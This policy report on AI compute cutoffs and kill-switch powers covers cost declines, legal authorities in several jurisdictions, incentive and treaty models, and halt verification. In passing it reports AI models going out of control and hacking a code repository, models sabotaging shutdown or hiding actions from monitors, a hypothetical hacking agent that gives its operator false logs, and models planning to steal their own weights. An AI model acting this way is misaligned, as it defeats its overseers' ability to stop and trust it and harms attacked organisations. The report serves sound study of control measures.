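Extra serving-time compute doesn't always let a weaker model match a stronger one. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, although each run allowed 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

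### What runs on one consumer machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier.

Epoch's newer index scores allow a rough check of the 2025 estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights. The hobbyist model Qwable-v1 is the same size and fits on one consumer graphics card when compressed. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model released about six months earlier. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, ten months before Qwen 3.5 Flash was released. These comparisons suggest a lag of six to ten months, in line with the estimate. However, the Qwen score is uncertain by several points, compression could lower it, and small models are often tuned for benchmarks.

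Speed is the main limit on what someone can do with such a machine. At 100 tokens a second, the card would take under three hours to process a million tokens but nearly four months to process a billion, which is roughly the scale of AISI's week-long tasks. A cutoff therefore can't take last year's AI ability at short tasks away from people who own a good gaming computer, but it could keep them from finishing long tasks in a useful time.

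### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

An actor who has lost most of its compute benefits whenever the same task starts to need less. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to November 2025. It fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, with wide uncertainty:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
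|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate is consistent with no fall. On the science questions, the rate of the fall also varied with the score, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest group of models to a factor of 31 a year for the strongest.

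Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million that December. Because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, the cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

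A much faster rate of price decline is still cited. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on science questions had fallen 40-fold a year, with rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold across different tests and performance levels. That estimate used the price per token and ignored how many tokens a model writes, so it misses much of the cost of reasoning models. In its reply to Ord, Epoch concedes that the estimate is not ideal evidence.

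AISI's hacking tests show how erratic prices can be. On tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much per task as GLM-5.2, which came out four months later ($15.17 compared with $6.12). Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later ($12.50 compared with $0.28). Some of this variation probably reflects differences in the companies' profit margins.

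An actor under a compute cutoff needs to know how fast the compute requirement falls, and it falls more slowly than the price. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking only at open-weight models, whose sellers compete hard, and removing the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining fall, from better models and software, was threefold each year. Cheaper chips add a factor of about 1.4 a year, but only for an actor who can buy new ones. Epoch AI's hardware figures are similar. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year.

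### A simple restoration time

Suppose a capability needs compute C on the day of the cutoff, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it is C / gᵗ. If the cutoff leaves the actor a fraction f of C, the actor regains the capability when the requirement has fallen to what is left:

C / gᵗ = f × C

Cancelling C and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall, g | Basis for the figure | Half the compute left | 10% left | 1% left |
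|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Prices for the weakest models | 16 months | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 | Better models and software alone | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 | Low end of the usual price range | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | High end of the usual price range | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 40 | Epoch's older price estimate | 2 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The 15-month figure relies on an estimate that Epoch now doubts. If an actor kept only 1% of its chips, a better-supported estimate is that the cutoff would hold for a bit over four years. Two years is plausible only if the actor benefits from almost everything that has made AI cheaper.

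These are the times needed to return to the original scale of work. Ord's actor with a few important tasks can run them more slowly, so the cutoff may stop that actor for only weeks or months. An operator that had been wasting compute also recovers sooner. If it used ten times as much as it needed, a 99% cut leaves it with 10% of what it needs, and at g = 3 it recovers in about two years instead of four.

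### Which assumptions matter most

The formula assumes that the actor's remaining compute stays fixed, but an actor outside the reach of export controls can buy more. If its compute grows by a factor h each year, the restoration time becomes

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × h)

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. With g = 3 and f = 1%, an actor that kept up with 2.6-fold growth would recover in about 2.2 years. At 4.6-fold growth, recovery would take about 1.75 years, though some of that growth may come from software improvements that g already includes.

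The actor must also be able to use the improvements. A thief who keeps running the same stolen weights benefits from faster serving software, but much of the fall in cost comes from newer, smaller models, including distilled ones. The thief would have to distil a model or switch to someone else's to get those savings. If the cheaper models are all closed and their developers refuse to serve the thief, g could be well below 3.

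Costs may also fall more slowly in future. Epoch suggests that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the fall for real work.

More seriously, the cutoff itself can change g. If a government cuts off one customer or one country, researchers elsewhere keep reducing the compute that AI needs, and the target benefits from whatever they publish. If governments stop most of the world's AI chips, they also stop many of the experiments that lead to these reductions, and the large models that produce training data for small ones. Nobody has measured how much g would fall. If it halved from 3 to 1.5, an actor left with 1% of its compute would need about 11 years to recover. g would take time to fall, because developers could still apply methods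 they had already discovered. A broad cutoff would also delay new open-weight models, so customers would wait longer too.

All these times are for regaining an old capability, and everyone outside the cutoff would keep improving in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as developers used bigger models and longer reasoning. A military that recovered its 2026 capability in 2030 might therefore still be far behind its rivals. That lag would offer little protection to old, unprotected systems, since a 2026 model would still work against them.

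### Is a delay of months enough?

*The Wrong Lever*, an essay on the June withdrawal, argues that "an off-switch grips only what obeys" and that each use pushes more customers towards open weights, which no order can recall. It cites Kimi K3's arrival a month after the withdrawal as evidence that control is slipping away.

The essay is right that people running open-weight models can ignore an order, as anyone running Kimi K2.7 could in June. But K3 is weaker evidence than the essay suggests, since UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the best models at hacking. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch measured in October holds, open-weight models will match the hacking ability of June's best closed models around the turn of the year. If governments had withdrawn every closed model at that level in June and kept them withdrawn, they could have denied that ability to most people for about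 half a year without restricting open-weight models.

A six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A cutoff that also removed the models from defenders would waste much of that time. Six months would also cover most of the time Anthropic and OpenAI need to replace the weak cryptography in their own systems, though probably not what slower organisations need.

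Some open-weight models already have other dangerous capabilities. In October, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Withdrawing closed models would not prevent such attacks. Firefox's developers could do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

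The case for a temporary cutoff is strongest when the danger comes from customers of closed models and someone is already working on a remedy that will take months. It is also strong when the emergency is short, such as an automated attack that defenders could contain in a few days if the model stopped. Closing accounts gains no time against someone who has stolen the weights of a frontier model and has a few dozen chips of their own.

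## Whether governments would order a cutoff, and whether rivals would join it

A six-month delay helps only if someone orders the cutoff soon enough, and in most countries it isn't clear who could. As of early December 2026, the European Union has the clearest legal power over models, and China probably has the most practical control over its own companies. Officials in the United States and the United Kingdom would have to rely mainly on laws written for other purposes.

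### US powers over models

The US government based its June order on export law, so the order formally covered only foreigners. No federal statute plainly lets an official make a developer stop serving Americans. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report republished by Lieu's office, links the bill to OpenAI's admission that its models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a major code repository where developers share AI models.

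The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop inference, cut off users' access or shut a model down, but only after deciding that a serious incident had already happened. Such incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing unintended damage that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Amazon's researchers reported no such incident in June, so the bill probably wouldn't have authorised the withdrawal of Fable 5.

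A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The company would have to preserve the weights so it could restore the model if it won.

The bill would also require the department to consider milder measures, including limiting a model's inference rate or compute and moving services that depend on the model to an earlier version. It applies only to companies that offer access to others, so it would not cover someone running stolen weights in private. A developer that had published its weights could stop its own service but not other people's copies. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

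California may act sooner. On November 18, Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

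California's existing safety law is much weaker. In 2025 an Assembly committee noted that the bill that became this law, SB 53, dealt with shutdown only by requiring disclosure. Unlike an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, it would not require developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down.

### US powers over data centres

Officials have even less power over the buildings. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. The paper treats a grid cutoff as the last of six steps, after detecting the problem, revoking the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. A different company may control each step, and a forced disconnection fails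 if officials miss a single network path.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The model's developer can't stop the attacks because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs. If the data centre's operator won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time.

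Cutting grid power might not stop the agent anyway. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connections.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate emergency as their example because officials facing one that threatened civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. The legal gaps therefore matter most when the danger is serious but disputed. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. The federal bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown capability, but that wouldn't help in the example, where the developer doesn't control the hardware.

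### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act governs supply within the EU, so a provider could comply by blocking customers there while serving everyone else. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

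The Commission's procedure doesn't look designed for an emergency lasting hours, since it may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Data protection law has worked faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored access four weeks later.

In the UK, members of both houses of Parliament proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked on the Commons amendment with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that this amendment would let ministers direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal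 in the Lords, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying the BBC, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere. This is a good objection to blocking British users, but a weaker one to a power to switch off British data centres. If an attack is coming from chips in Britain, switching them off helps even if the model also runs elsewhere, at least until the attacker moves. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations, but they did not use that power even during the Covid pandemic.

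China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can also restrict communications in a region during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. In June 2025, several competing Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams, to prevent cheating. It isn't clear that officials ordered this, but the suspension shows that Chinese companies can withdraw one capability together on a planned date. The Chinese government has no comparable control over Chinese open-weight models that people abroad have downloaded.

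| Jurisdiction | Existing power over a model | Existing power over a data centre | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on foreign access | No fast, lawful way to cut power | AI Kill Switch Act |
| California | No general shutdown power | No general shutdown power | Shutdown orders when a company refuses to act |
| European Union | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU, and data protection orders | Mostly left to national governments | |
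| United Kingdom | No specific shutdown power | Temporary emergency regulations, untested for this | Two amendments, which the government opposes |
| China | Suspension of a provider's service | Regional limits on communications | |

### What an order would cost

Even officials with clear power to order a cutoff might hesitate because of the disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to a risk to business continuity, and McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world.

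Italy's ChatGPT ban is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured the effects of a government order cutting off an AI service. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. They first reported that Italians' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass internet blocks. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found less dramatic effects. Experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Most programmers in 2023 used AI as an optional aid, so a company whose agents now work unattended would probably lose much more in a cutoff.

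Shutting down data centres would also stop work unrelated to AI. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, games and government websites for about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. An order covering many regions for weeks would cost far more. Withdrawing a single model might cost customers little if they can switch to another, as many did in June. Customers who arrange a substitute in advance therefore make it easier for a government to order a cutoff.

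A cutoff can hurt defenders more than attackers, as US allies complained when they lost access to Mythos 5. Suppose attackers attempt 100 break-ins a week and defenders using AI stop 90%, so ten succeed. If a cutoff halves the attempts to 50 but leaves defenders able to stop only 70%, 15 succeed. A government could avoid this by exempting a list of approved defenders, but arranging such a list took two weeks in June, so the government would have to prepare it before the emergency.

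A provider loses revenue while its model is off. Under the US bill, defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, which is less than the daily revenue of any company earning more than $7.3 billion a year. The largest developers earn far more than that, so the fine alone might not persuade one to switch off its main product. The threat of a court order and of losing the government's goodwill would probably matter more.

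### Who should hold the switch

The holder of an off switch may wait too long to use it if doing so costs a lot of money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off data centres that bring in revenue. It points out that developers who saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss the incidents and kept the models running.

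A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a shutdown costs the developer $50 million and its customers $200 million, while a real emergency would do $10 billion of harm. The developer expects to bear 5% of that harm, or $500 million, through lawsuits and lost business. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, and a shutdown would prevent all the harm, then

the developer gains from stopping if p × 500 > 50, so p > 10%

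society gains from stopping if p × 10,000 > 250, so p > 2.5%

When the probability is between 2.5% and 10%, the developer has a financial reason to keep the model running even though stopping would be better for society as a whole.

One proposed remedy is to give a regulator control of the switch and let companies claim damages if the regulator uses it needlessly. A regulator that bore none of the cost would have reason to stop a model on the slightest suspicion. If it had to pay the full $250 million for each false alarm, it would compare p × 10,000 with (1 − p) × 250 and act when p exceeded about 2.4%, close to the best threshold for society. If it compensated only the developer, it would ignore customers' losses and act too readily, at about 0.5%.

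"Needlessly" is hard to define. If officials act whenever the risk is 5%, 19 out of 20 shutdowns will be false alarms, even though each was reasonable when they ordered it. Compensating companies for all 19 would cost $4.75 billion, less than the $10 billion of harm prevented in the remaining case, but few agencies could survive that record politically. If companies could claim compensation only when officials had acted unreasonably on the evidence they had, claims would be rare and the regulator would have less reason to be careful. The question does not arise under the US bill, which has no compensation clause, so companies and their customers would bear the losses.

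A public switch carries other risks. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring one would lead to disaster. For example, an attacker could steal control of the switch and disable the AI that hospitals or network defenders rely on. A government could also misuse it against a company it disliked.

Developers will need their own switches in any case, because they can act faster than a regulator. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which an AI monitor watches the company's agents. California's recommended division, in which the state steps in only if the company refuses, seems sensible for a system that goes wrong inside a developer's own data centre. It leaves the decision to the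 people who know the system best, but not if they have a financial reason to delay.

### A cutoff between rival states

A government may also hesitate because a rival might keep its own models running. Suppose AI endangers both state A and state B, and each must decide whether to halt its models. In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
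| A halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer a joint halt (4) to no halt (2), but the worst outcome for each is to halt alone (0). If A thinks B will halt with probability q, A does better by halting when

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), so q > 2/3

Two states that both want a halt could therefore both continue because neither is confident enough that the other will stop. Verification helps by limiting how much a state loses if it halts and the other does not. If A could detect cheating soon enough to restart its own models, its payoff from halting alone might rise from 0 to 1, and A would need only q > 1/2 to halt.

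The game is different if running the only active models gives a state a large military advantage. If continuing alone is worth 5, for example, each state does better by continuing, even if it is certain the other will halt. An agreement would need penalties, or the prospect of losing future cooperation, to deter cheating. But if the danger comes from a state's own runaway model, that state may gain by switching it off even if no other state halts.

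A joint halt is therefore most likely when both governments believe that the AI endangers them directly and that continuing offers little advantage, and least likely when each regards its models as weapons or defences against the other. The June order didn't test this because it applied to only one company.

### What each side could check

Inspectors can confirm that a large data centre has stopped far more easily than they can confirm that a whole country has.

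| Check | What it can show | Speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and heat | Whether a known building is still working hard | Minutes with meters in place, longer by satellite | Small sites, and which computing is AI |
| Resident inspectors or cameras | Whether AI servers are unplugged | Almost at once | Undeclared sites |
| Visiting inspectors | The same | Usually days | Work that finished before they arrived |
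| Chip records | How many chips the state should be able to account for | Almost at once, if the records already exist | Smuggled chips, and whether any chip is running |

A data centre can run on its own generators, so metering its grid connection is not enough. Inspectors would need to measure the generators' output too, or look for heat.

Visiting inspectors may arrive too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for controlling compute. Under that treaty, a state can keep a short-notice "challenge" inspection team out of the suspected site for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. In that time, an operator could complete seven consecutive runs on the same chips, each as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which suggests that governments can be reluctant to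 use such a power.

Small sites are the largest gap. The 18 H100 chips needed to hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3 would draw about 23 kilowatts, including cooling, at the rate used earlier for large clusters. That could easily go unnoticed in a large office building. If a country had a million such chips and its records covered 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could hold about 550 copies of the model.

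A joint halt with those gaps would still stop most high-volume uses, but neither side could be very sure that the other had stopped a small, important hacking operation. Governments could therefore verify a limit on the total volume of serving much sooner than a complete ban.

### How treaty proposals treat serving

Most published plans, including the Compute Pause Button, focus on training and give less attention to stopping existing models. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for halting dangerous AI and treat restricting inference as a separate capacity from restricting training. Their Last-minute Wake-up plan deals most directly with serving. Governments would first respond to an acute emergency with the kinds of shutdown described earlier, then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. They could switch chips off completely or allow only work that inspectors had verified as safe.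 The lasting rules would mainly limit training but might also restrict existing models that were dangerous. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute.

Their Chip Production Moratorium would stop factories from making new AI chips. Rival states could verify this fairly easily, but it would not affect models running on existing chips in the short term. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for two decades, relies on licences and bans on dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement. The serving cap in *Keep the Future Human* would affect only the largest operators.

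*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to develop destabilising AI. Sabotage needs no agreement or inspectors, but it works better against a large training cluster than against a service spread over many sites. A state that tried it during a crisis could also start a wider conflict.

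The measures these plans depend on vary in readiness. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. Reaching small or hidden operators would require software monitoring, restrictions on consumer hardware and controls built into chips, all of which they give their lowest grade for readiness. They want international chip tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder, but they suspect that governments may not take a halt seriously until after an emergency.
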